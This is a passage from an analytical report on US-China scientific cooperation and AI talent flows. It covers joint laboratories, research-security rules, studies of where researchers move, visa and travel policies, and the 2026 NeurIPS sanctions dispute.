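The layers now have to learn only a correction to *x*. If no correction would help, they can learn to output zero, and the extra depth does no damage. The team trained networks of 152 layers with this design. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses the same shortcut.

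American companies gained a method they still use. China also gained, because the laboratory employed and trained researchers there. Bucknall and colleagues judge that American joint ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. Critics of such laboratories count that boost as a loss to the United States. Simon and Wagner cite a 2021 Defense One article by Klon Kitchen and Bill Drexel titled *Pull U.S. AI Research out of China*. Critics worry partly about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the army draws on civilian technology.

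The paper is weak evidence of a loss, because publication gave the method to everyone at once. The critics have a better argument about people, since several years in a strong laboratory might turn someone into a researcher who could have written the paper, which reading it would not do. How much China gained depends on what its researchers would have done without Microsoft. Some would have gone to American universities, and others would have joined Chinese companies and perhaps published less. Nobody can test this, and the same uncertainty applies to any joint laboratory proposed today.

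### The science agreement and the China Initiative

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, and their successors renewed it about every five years. In August 2023 it came within days of lapsing. Two Stanford physicists, Steve Kivelson and Peter Michelson, spent a weekend writing a letter of protest and soon had more than 1,000 endorsements, as Scientific American's *Broken U.S.-China Science Cooperation Needs Repair, Not Persecution* recounts. The governments then extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, according to Roach's *From Russia With Love*.

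A U.S. House committee objected that China was gaining too much from the agreement, as a speaker noted in the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship* (2024). The objection concerned China's gains relative to those of the United States.

The governments renewed the agreement in December 2024 on tighter terms. According to Simon and Wagner, these include a reciprocity requirement, closer oversight of project data and a binding way to settle disputes. Nature described the restrictions as "severe" in a headline. Such agreements matter most to government bodies, such as the two countries' earthquake agencies, which work together on early warning. AI researchers mostly work in universities and companies and can write joint papers without an agreement, so it matters less to them.

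The China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, affected academics more directly. Under it, the US Justice Department pursued economic espionage and also charged scientists whom it accused of hiding ties to China. Simon and Wagner note that joint papers began to fall around the same time, but the timing does not prove that the prosecutions caused the fall. Joint papers peaked in 2017, a year before the programme began, and papers reflect decisions that scientists made earlier still. The pandemic then closed borders, and China was trying to rely less on foreign partners. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35 percent in 2000 to under 18 percent by 2023.

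CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found that the tension had slowed American publishing and progress in some fields. Simon and Wagner report that many Chinese researchers now see American partners as a danger to their careers, and that some research groups avoid them without being ordered to.

In a 2026 survey experiment, Furnas, Jia, Roberts and Wang described the same research project to different Americans, changing only whether the foreign partner was in China or Germany. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 28 percent of the 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts surveyed gave unconditional support to the Chinese version, compared with 68 percent for the German one. Scientists also rated the Chinese version lower, including Asian American scientists and those who had worked with Chinese colleagues.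 The penalty appeared in all four fields tested, from robotics to environmental science. If people were responding only to military risk, the penalty should have been much smaller for environmental science.

### Rules on both sides

American policy on open research is still based on NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify whatever it needs to protect. Later research security rules, meant to stop foreign states from exploiting open research, have added penalties, funding limits and duties to disclose foreign ties. University researchers may also have to check the Commerce Control List of goods and software that need an export licence for some destinations.

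The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2026, would go much further, barring researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or people. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports, citing the journal *Science*, that the ban would cover joint papers, data sharing, staff exchanges and even joint supervision of students.

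The federal government paid for 55 percent of American academic research in the 2024 fiscal year, so the bill would affect most universities. It would barely affect the leading AI companies, which fund their own research and hold the most valuable AI secrets. The bill would therefore mainly restrict university research, most of which is published and available to China anyway.

China limits exchange as well. Under rules in force since 2022, an organisation needs a government security assessment before it can send "important data" abroad. The rules most affect fields such as medicine, where Chinese hospitals contribute large sets of patient records. A joint study of accidents with Chinese AI products would probably need data from China, though a theoretical paper on machine learning may not. China's last two five-year plans also lack the separate section on international science cooperation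 that the 2016–20 plan contained. The Quincy Institute cautions that the omission doesn't mean China has lost interest.

### Smart openness or closing off

Experts disagree about whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science. In November 2026, Brookings published differing views in *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* The most detailed proposal for staying open comes from the Quincy Institute, which generally favours restraint in American foreign policy. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, would have scientific societies sort every field into green, yellow or red. The assessment would start with what kind of harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

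| Category | Which fields belong in it | Who could take part | Where AI might fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | All three risks are low | Anyone | Some theoretical machine learning |
| Yellow | At least one risk is elevated | Mainly allies, with projects registered | Computer vision, autonomous decision systems |
| Red | Two or more risks are high, or the consequences would be catastrophic | Americans only, outside cleared channels | Military AI, and for now AI as a whole |

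Panels of specialists would divide broad fields such as AI into smaller ones and review the categories every year. Universities would get a standard procedure for yellow projects. A register would record who was working with whom, without the details of the research, and the designers would try to keep it from becoming a tool of surveillance. Wagner and Simon hope that a scientist who followed the procedure could then work with Chinese colleagues without falling under suspicion. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have also asked for clear boundaries between security and development, as reported by Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*

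The yellow category has a serious flaw. It restricts many projects to allies, yet Wagner and Simon also want Americans to seek out Chinese partners in fields where China leads. They allow case-by-case review for some yellow fields and petitions for exceptions, but a university official could still cite the same document to approve or refuse a Chinese partner. They do call the scheme a working hypothesis, and compiled its list of fields with help from Anthropic's Claude.

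People who want less cooperation doubt that China will keep to the spirit of any such scheme. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that Beijing combines research, industrial policy, cyber operations and military modernisation in a single system, and gets more from its science budget by exploiting foreign research. In Senate testimony, Atkinson (2026) urged limits on China's access to American scientific knowledge and more partnerships with allies. At a National Academies event, Puglisi rejected the common claim that the United States needs China to deal with global problems. Puglisi called for transparency, reciprocity and a clear recognition that China always acts in its own interests, but not for an end to contact.

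Cutting joint papers is not enough to hold Chinese science back. Joint papers fell by nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2022, while China's total output almost doubled. Simon and Wagner also cite an analysis by Nature in which China overtook the United States in the most highly cited papers. These figures don't show that cooperation was harmless, since China might have advanced faster with more of it, and paper counts don't measure what its army learned.

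The evidence for openness also has weaknesses. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli and colleagues, bases the finding in its title on 5 million AI papers and more than 350,000 scientists. Clarivate, a research data company, also finds that international papers are cited more than domestic ones. But strong scientists find foreign partners more easily, and a paper with authors in two countries has colleagues in both who are ready to cite it. Some of the advantage would probably remain if the same people had worked separately.

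Simon and Wagner argue mainly that Americans need to see what the leading Chinese laboratories are doing. This is convincing for chemistry, where Chinese institutions hold the top ten places in the Nature Index, a ranking based on papers in selected journals. It is less convincing for AI, where American companies lead and Chinese researchers have more to learn from them. Researchers can also sometimes study the other country's work without a co-author there. Knight found that 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS used Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, and Americans can study Chinese models in the same way. A joint project also gives researchers information that is left out of a release, such as failed experiments and the reasons for a choice, but each side might want to protect exactly that information.

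McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, recommends selective decoupling rather than either extreme. That is the most reasonable reading of this evidence, but much depends on how precisely officials choose what to restrict. Karplus, Morgan and Victor, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, would look for areas where cooperation offers large gains and can survive political shocks. In AI safety, a list of fields is too coarse to identify such areas. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification mechanisms among the safest subjects for rivals to cooperate on, but a device that checks how a company uses advanced chips would fall under semiconductors, which Wagner and Simon provisionally mark red. They mark natural language processing as possibly yellow or green, although that field produced today's most capable models. A panel that classified projects by what each partner would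 learn, rather than by field, could approve work on the device and look much harder at projects in natural language processing.

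## The movement of AI researchers between countries

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a review panel that can refuse a joint project has little control over this. Someone who learns to train models at an American university and then joins a Chinese company brings years of experience, perhaps without ever writing a joint paper. Both countries can use a published method, but a researcher usually works in only one of them at a time, so governments tend to see a researcher's move as a gain for one country and a loss for the other.

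The debate relies on two measures. A stay rate is the share of foreign researchers in a country who still work there after a given number of years. A country's share of talent is the percentage of the world's top researchers who work there at a given time. Recent studies find a high stay rate for Chinese AI researchers in the United States and a falling American share of talent, and both findings can be right.

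### Who stayed in the United States

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started from a Paulson Institute dataset of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a conference that accepts about one submission in five. They classed researchers with a paper there as "top-tier" and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. In 2019, 100 of the 675 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of those 100 still worked for American institutions, 10 for Chinese ones and 3 elsewhere.

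Of the 87, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors and 6 are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term, so the result is close to normal. That is surprising after six years of events that included threats of a complete ban on Chinese students, pandemic travel bans and the last years of the China Initiative. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

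Because the sample included only 100 researchers, the true rate for all such researchers could plausibly be between about 79 and 92 percent. Everyone in the sample had published at a leading conference by 2019, so the result may not apply to students who arrived later. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, a business news site, that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay and 30 percent return to China. That is one person's impression, but it concerns a younger group.

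### More top researchers in China

The newest count, Ma and Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), covers far more people. It traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors of the 5,823 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and again defined origin by where they earned their first degree. The data came from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the main shares to one decimal place.

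| Authors at NeurIPS | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China's share grew because there were more Chinese-origin researchers and a larger proportion of them stayed in China. The increase in their number would have raised China's share by about 6 percentage points even if they had been no more likely to stay than in 2022. Their greater tendency to stay added about 7 more. Ma and Yang attribute this tendency to the growth of China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma called the industry "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot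 AI as examples.

The data are not precise enough to justify the decimals. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, and Sheehan and Zhuang give that year's shares as 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count, which it attributes to The Economist, showing that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Half is less than Ma and Yang's 57 percent, but both show an increase.

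A bigger problem is that this count, like the counts of joint papers, misses unpublished company research. If an American company stops publishing its best work, the researchers who did it drop out of the sample even though they have not moved. Google led the 2022 ranking and Peking University leads the 2025 one, which may partly reflect what each allows its staff to publish. The "top" group is also broad, with more than 25,000 people. The count is good evidence about where the next generation of researchers is working, but weaker evidence about the few hundred who design the most capable models.

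### How a high stay rate and a falling share fit together

Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 1,000 top AI researchers, of whom 460 work in the United States. Over the next few years, 90 percent of them stay and 46 leave, 36 of them for China. In the same period, 1,000 new researchers join the field, doubling its size, and about half of them train and find work in China.

| Invented example | United States | China | Elsewhere | World |
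|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 460 | 270 | 270 | 1,000 |
| Departures from the United States | −46 | +36 | +10 | 0 |
| New researchers | +270 | +510 | +220 | +1,000 |
| Researchers at the end | 684 | 816 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share at the start | 46% | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Share at the end | 34% | 41% | 25% | 100% |

The American share fell by 12 percentage points, although nine out of ten researchers stayed and the number working in the United States rose by almost half. If nobody had left, it would still have fallen to 36.5 percent. Departures therefore explain only about 2 of the 12 points, and the rest comes from where new researchers started work.

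Keeping established researchers and attracting new ones require different policies. A permanent visa for a professor who has been in California for a decade does not help to recruit a 22-year-old in Beijing who is choosing a doctoral programme. The United States still does well at keeping researchers. Ma and Yang report that 89 percent of top researchers with an American first degree work there. Its problem is attracting new ones, since only 13 percent of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States.

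### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

In October 2026 a New York Times article described China's difficulty in recruiting foreign AI researchers. The Straits Times' reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) more specifically describes the one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China.

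The ratio comes from Ma and Yang's study and appears to compare the numbers of researchers already in each country, not the numbers who moved in 2025. They state the earlier edition's ratio more clearly, as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China in 2022. "Origin" again means the country of the first degree. Yang Zhilin moved from the United States back to China and founded Moonshot AI after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but the ratio excludes him because his first degree, from Tsinghua University, makes him a Chinese-origin researcher in China. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then returned to China would count as a US-origin researcher there.

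Much of the imbalance also comes from the difference in size between the two groups. The 2025 sample has more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as US-origin ones, so the ratio would be about 4 to 1 even if members of both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The actual ratio of 30 to 1 means that a Chinese-origin researcher was roughly seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-origin researcher was to work in China.

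Ma and Yang's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and "net loss" of 1,729 for China are also easy to misread as migration during 2025. The American figure seems to be the net result of all the moves these people have made since university, some of them decades ago, because it almost exactly matches the difference between the 34 percent of the sample who work in the United States and the 13 percent who took a first degree there.

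The ratio also leaves out researchers from every other country, so it is a poor measure of how well China attracts foreigners in general. The study's other figures allow a rough estimate. Chinese-origin researchers make up 57 percent of the sample, and 69 percent of them work in China, which is about 39 percent of the whole sample. In total, 40.6 percent of the sample works in China, which leaves between one and two percentage points for everyone else. Only about 3 in every 100 top AI researchers in China therefore took their first degree abroad, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens. The Times was right that China recruits few foreigners, and this estimate supports the point better than the ratio does.

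### The people behind DeepSeek

Neither count shows whether a country needs foreign-trained researchers to build a leading model. DeepSeek is a useful test because it names the researchers who wrote its technical papers. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, Hoover Institution, 2026) traces 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers, up to the April 2026 paper on its V4 model. It identifies past employers and universities for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

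The finding that over half had never worked or studied outside China therefore applies only to authors with known histories. Because the histories of the other 85 are missing, the true share for all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) covered the first 223 authors and found a slightly higher share, 55.2 percent, among those with known histories.

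DeepSeek's core team has more varied backgrounds. Johnston and Zegart identify 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only 10 of them have purely Chinese careers. The other 21 either spent time abroad or have incomplete records. Across the whole group, 80 authors have had an American affiliation. They are the most cited authors in the group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

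Johnston and Zegart's sample is weak evidence for their conclusion that the United States trains researchers but fails to retain them. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, but everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers. A survey of Google's Chinese-born staff would similarly show that nearly all of them had stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has a milder form of this bias, since it starts with people who were already working in the United States. However, they did not select people by where they later ended up, so their study is a better guide to how many leave.

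The Hoover study is more convincing about China's independence from foreign training. At least 145 people with no recorded training outside China helped build some of the world's best open-weight models. American visa policy could not have kept these people in the United States, because they have no record of training there.

### American visas since 2025

Foreign AI researchers usually enter the United States on a student visa, work for a while after graduating and then move to an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to tighten the rules for all three steps.

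International students in the United States can stay for as long as their course lasts, under a rule called "duration of status". In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security finalised a rule that would admit them for a fixed period of up to four years and require them to apply if they need longer. American doctorates usually take more than four years, so most doctoral students would have to apply at least once during their research. A federal court blocked the new rule nationwide on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect. Duration of status still applies while the lawsuit continues, according to the American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students*.

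Foreign students in the United States can work in their field after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT), for up to three years if they studied science or engineering. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a $70,000 fee for OPT, with another $30,000 for science and engineering students, according to Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee*.

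The H-1B visa has changed the most. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a six-figure charge on H-1B workers hired from abroad. A judge later struck it down as an illegal tax, according to Accounting Today's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). About two months after that ruling, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit on these visas. Unlike the earlier charge, the new fee would also apply to workers already in the United States, such as foreign graduates of American universities. Universities are exempt from the annual limit, so the fee would fall mainly on companies.

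If both proposed fees took effect, hiring one foreign AI graduate and keeping that person after OPT would cost $203,265 in fees alone. A leading AI company that pays its researchers far more than that each year would probably pay the fees. A start-up or a small safety nonprofit might hire someone else, unless the nonprofit qualified for an exemption.

Foreign student enrolment in the United States is already falling. New enrolments fell by 17.7 percent in the 2025/26 academic year, according to the Institute of International Education's annual count, reported in Nair's *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data* (2026). The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports another 15 percent fall in an autumn 2026 survey of 809 American institutions. Foreign graduate students matter most for AI research, and their total number fell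 by 13 percent in 2025/26 and by 15 percent in the autumn survey, according to *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article puts the number of students from China at 254,000 in 2025/26, down from a peak of 373,000 six years earlier.

New rules can explain only part of this. When students enrolled in autumn 2026, neither the four-year limit nor the new H-1B fee was in force, and the government had not yet proposed the OPT fee. Universities blamed existing visa and entry restrictions, the rising cost of an American degree and stronger recruitment by other countries. Fanta Aw, who heads an association of international educators, added that students worried about cuts to research funding and found the United States too uncertain. Proposed rules may also discourage people, since a doctoral student has to guess what the rules will be in five years. In the same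 survey, 95 percent of universities said that students would probably consider other countries if they could not work in the United States after graduating.

These figures cover all subjects, from business to engineering, so they don't directly measure the fall in AI researchers. The effect on AI will also take years to appear. Most people who published at NeurIPS in 2025 chose their university well before the recent changes, so today's American share mainly reflects older policies.

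### China's recruitment and travel limits

China has made it easier for foreign scientists to come and harder for some of its own to leave. It introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025 and also offers large research grants to foreigners. Ma and Yang's figures can't show whether the visa works, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025, before the visa existed. Their sample does show that China had attracted few foreign AI researchers by then.

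Chinese companies seem to have had more success recruiting Chinese researchers abroad. KrASIA reports that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou set up booths at NeurIPS to recruit them, and that Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent. Sheehan told the site that China offered very few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but many by 2025.

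New Chinese rules, in force since 15 September 2026, allow the government to ban citizens from leaving if it decides that they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". The government can also stop people from leaving if they break the rules on technology imports and exports. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and that outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

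The Chinese government has also reportedly restricted foreign travel by particular people since early 2026, including leading AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Officials had grown more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal China later forced Meta to undo. These details come from *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report.

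Nobody has yet measured the effect of these travel limits, but they could hurt China's own recruitment, because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether they will be able to leave again. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers may choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. The limits will also make future talent studies harder to interpret. Before 2026, a rise in the number of Chinese researchers who stayed in China could reflect better jobs there, but from 2026 some may have stayed because they could not get permission to leave.

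### Europe, South Korea and Singapore

Other governments have tried to benefit from the difficulties in the United States. The European Commission launched the Choose Europe programme in May 2025, with €500 million to attract researchers from abroad by 2027. Britain followed in June with a £54 million Global Talent Fund. Both cover all of science and began too late to affect the NeurIPS 2025 figures.

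Only 60 percent of top AI researchers with a European first degree work in Europe, a lower retention rate than China's. This is why Europe wants programmes to recruit scientists. Europe has become slightly more attractive to work in since 2022, but ETH Zurich and Oxford both fell out of the ranking of leading institutions. A grant that brings in a few dozen established scientists will have little effect if many more of Europe's own graduates leave every year.

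South Korea keeps 77 percent of its researchers, second only to the United States. Its leading technical university, KAIST, rose twelve places in the ranking between 2022 and 2025, to third. Two Singaporean universities rose from 25th and 29th to 13th and 16th. These results are encouraging for smaller countries, although they do not isolate the effect of recruitment schemes. Good universities, well-paid jobs and stricter visa rules elsewhere could have had the same effect. India has been less successful. Its share of top researchers fell by 2 percentage points, and none of its institutions made the ranking in either year.

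### Do foreign researchers strengthen the United States or its rivals?

American politicians who want fewer Chinese students often argue that these students transfer technology to China. The ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China give this argument some support, because they went on to do unusually influential work. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models in the world. Among DeepSeek's authors, those with American experience are also the most cited.

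None of this shows that anyone took secrets. A doctoral student mostly works on research that the university will publish, while an employee of OpenAI or Google may know methods that the company has never disclosed. If the concern is secret knowledge, Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent matters more than a student's return from Carnegie Mellon, and stricter student visas are a poorly targeted way to protect it. The United States also gets some of the benefit from these moves, because many of its start-ups now build products on Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models.

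Keeping Chinese students out would also deprive the United States of many researchers. If it had never admitted the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample, it would have prevented 10 from taking American training back to China, but it would have lost the 87 who stayed. Excluding them would make sense only if each person who returned did the United States almost nine times as much harm as each person who stayed did it good. If the Texas student's estimate of 30 percent is right for younger researchers, the figure falls to a little over two. Even this calculation overstates the case for a ban, because it assumes that the excluded researchers would have learned nothing elsewhere. Half of DeepSeek's authors with known histories learned their profession in China, and the excluded researchers could have done the same.

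Data on where researchers took their first degrees support the claim that foreigners are the main source of American strength in AI research. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country. In Ma and Yang's sample, 34 percent of researchers work in the United States, but only about 12 percent both work there and took their first degree there. In 2019 the foreign-educated share was 69 percent, and the largest foreign group came from China. These figures probably understate the contribution of immigrants, because foreign students who took a first degree in the United States are counted as American.

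Sheehan and Zhuang also attribute America's strength in AI to its better access to advanced chips and its companies' larger number of users worldwide. Although some foreign researchers may have taken places that Americans would have filled, the United States could not quickly replace most of them, because only 13 percent of the world's top researchers come out of American colleges. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore want more money for high schools as well as more predictable visas.

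The claim that migration spreads know-how not found in papers is the hardest to test. Economists call this know-how tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone who has it. An example is noticing early that a training run is going wrong. Li, of the Singaporean research school RSIS, described the effect of new barriers to migration in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026): "What stops moving is the tacit layer."

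The claim is plausible, but none of the three talent studies tests it. They record where people studied and worked, and citations measure the influence of published work, not tacit knowledge. The evidence from DeepSeek's staff could support either view. Most of its researchers with known histories never left China, which suggests that they could learn enough from papers and public models. But they worked with 80 people who had been in the United States and could have taught them the rest. A proper test would compare similar Chinese teams, with and without returnees, working on the same problem.

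If the claim is right, it also applies to experience in safety research, which the United States might want a Chinese laboratory to have. Visa officers and the officials who enforce exit controls do not distinguish it from experience in making models more capable. In June 2026, Li expected that well-known researchers and founders would still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would move less. American rules do affect students and new graduates most. But China's travel limits, which it extended to executives' families three months after Li's forecast, affect the senior people Li expected to keep moving.

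## The 2026 dispute over sanctions at the NeurIPS conference

Researchers who stay in China still meet the rest of their field at international conferences. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is the largest in machine learning, and the talent studies use its authors as their sample. In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers announced a rule that would have excluded researchers at some of China's best-known technology companies. Four days later they apologised and corrected it.

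### Why NeurIPS papers matter for careers

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences rather than in journals. A NeurIPS paper is prestigious because volunteers review every submission and the conference rejects most of them. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5 percent, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Google researchers presented the transformer at NeurIPS in 2017.

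In China a paper's value also depends on the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society that sorts international conferences into classes. Universities use these classes when deciding on promotions and assessing performance, as the Chinese technology news site Leiphone explains in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. NeurIPS is in class A, the highest.

### What American sanctions law requires

A nonprofit foundation registered in California runs NeurIPS, so American sanctions law applies even when the conference meets abroad. The strictest sanctions cover people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). The government freezes their American assets, and Americans may not do business with them or provide them services. The conference's current rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, counts peer review, editing and publishing as services.

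That is a cautious interpretation. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* recounts that in 2004 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under American trade embargoes. The reversal let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) keep reviewing papers from Iran and Cuba.

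*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) notes, however, that an embargo on a country differs from sanctions on a named organisation, and that no court has ruled on whether reviewing an SDN's paper is a forbidden service. The nearest precedent it finds is a 2024 legal settlement in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences under narrow conditions. A reviewer arguably does more for an author than a conference does for a speaker, because the reviewer's comments help improve the paper. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

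### Four days in March

The organisers published their handbook for authors on 23 March 2026. Its rules barred the foundation from providing services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", and it linked to an OFAC search tool that covers more than the SDN list. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

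On 25 March the CCF called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list if the organisers did not correct the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, condemned the rule on 26 March (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

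CAST's penalties took effect on 27 March, according to the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily. CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS, and offered to fund travel to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements in applications for its own projects, but would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society had assessed it.

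The organisers at first defended the rule as a legal requirement and said they were seeking legal advice, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Later on 27 March, soon after CAST announced its penalties, they called the rule an error. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and denied ever intending to go beyond its legal obligations.

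### Who was barred, and who still is

| List | What it means for those on it | Examples | Rule of 23 March | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Frozen assets, no business with Americans | Militant groups, drug traffickers | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list (Treasury) | Americans may not trade their securities | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC | Barred | Accepted |
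| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Limits on buying American technology | Huawei | Barred, according to WIRED | Accepted |

Accounts differ on which lists the linked tool covered. WIRED reports that it included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and names Tencent among the companies affected. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* names only the two Treasury lists. Huawei and SMIC would have been excluded under either account, but it is less certain that Tencent would have been. None of the lists that NeurIPS later dropped prohibits academic publishing.

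The corrected rule still excludes everyone on the SDN list and anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" an SDN. It does not define affiliation, so a university researcher with a part-time post at a sanctioned institute can't be sure that NeurIPS will review their paper. The rule also places OFAC in the State Department, although OFAC is part of the Treasury.

Tang says about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list, which would mean the corrected rule still excludes hundreds of them. That figure needs checking, because news coverage that week often confused the lists. For example, an AI-generated summary on Caixin's website wrongly described Huawei and SenseTime as SDNs.

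### Why the boycott was a serious threat

China supplies a large share of the conference's papers. The Economist found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. WIRED reports that Tsinghua University appeared on 390 papers, about 7 percent of the total and more than any other institution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts the share from all mainland Chinese institutions at only 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers. That figure is almost certainly too low, since about 41 percent of the authors in Ma and Yang's count work in China.

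The conference also depends on volunteers, who in 2025 included more than 20,000 reviewers and over 1,600 area chairs to oversee them. As a rough illustration, if each of the 21,575 submissions had needed four reviews, each reviewer would have read a little over four papers. If 30 percent of the reviewers had refused to take part and submissions had stayed the same, the others would have read more than six each. However, the CCF also asked its members to stop submitting, which would have reduced the number of papers along with the number of reviewers, rather than giving each remaining reviewer more work.

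The Chinese side also had some financial influence. Reuters noted that Huawei, whose research the rule would have barred, had sponsored the conference.

Researchers outside China also objected. At least six researchers publicly declined to serve as area chairs, including Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020. Jiang asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine learning conference with such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to any sanctioned institution, refused to review papers. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, called the original wording "pointless and self-destructive".

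It is therefore hard to know how much the Chinese boycott achieved by itself. The timing suggests that it hurried the organisers, who had been defending the rule shortly before. But the part they removed was also easy to remove, because the law had never required it.

### The IEEE dispute of 2019

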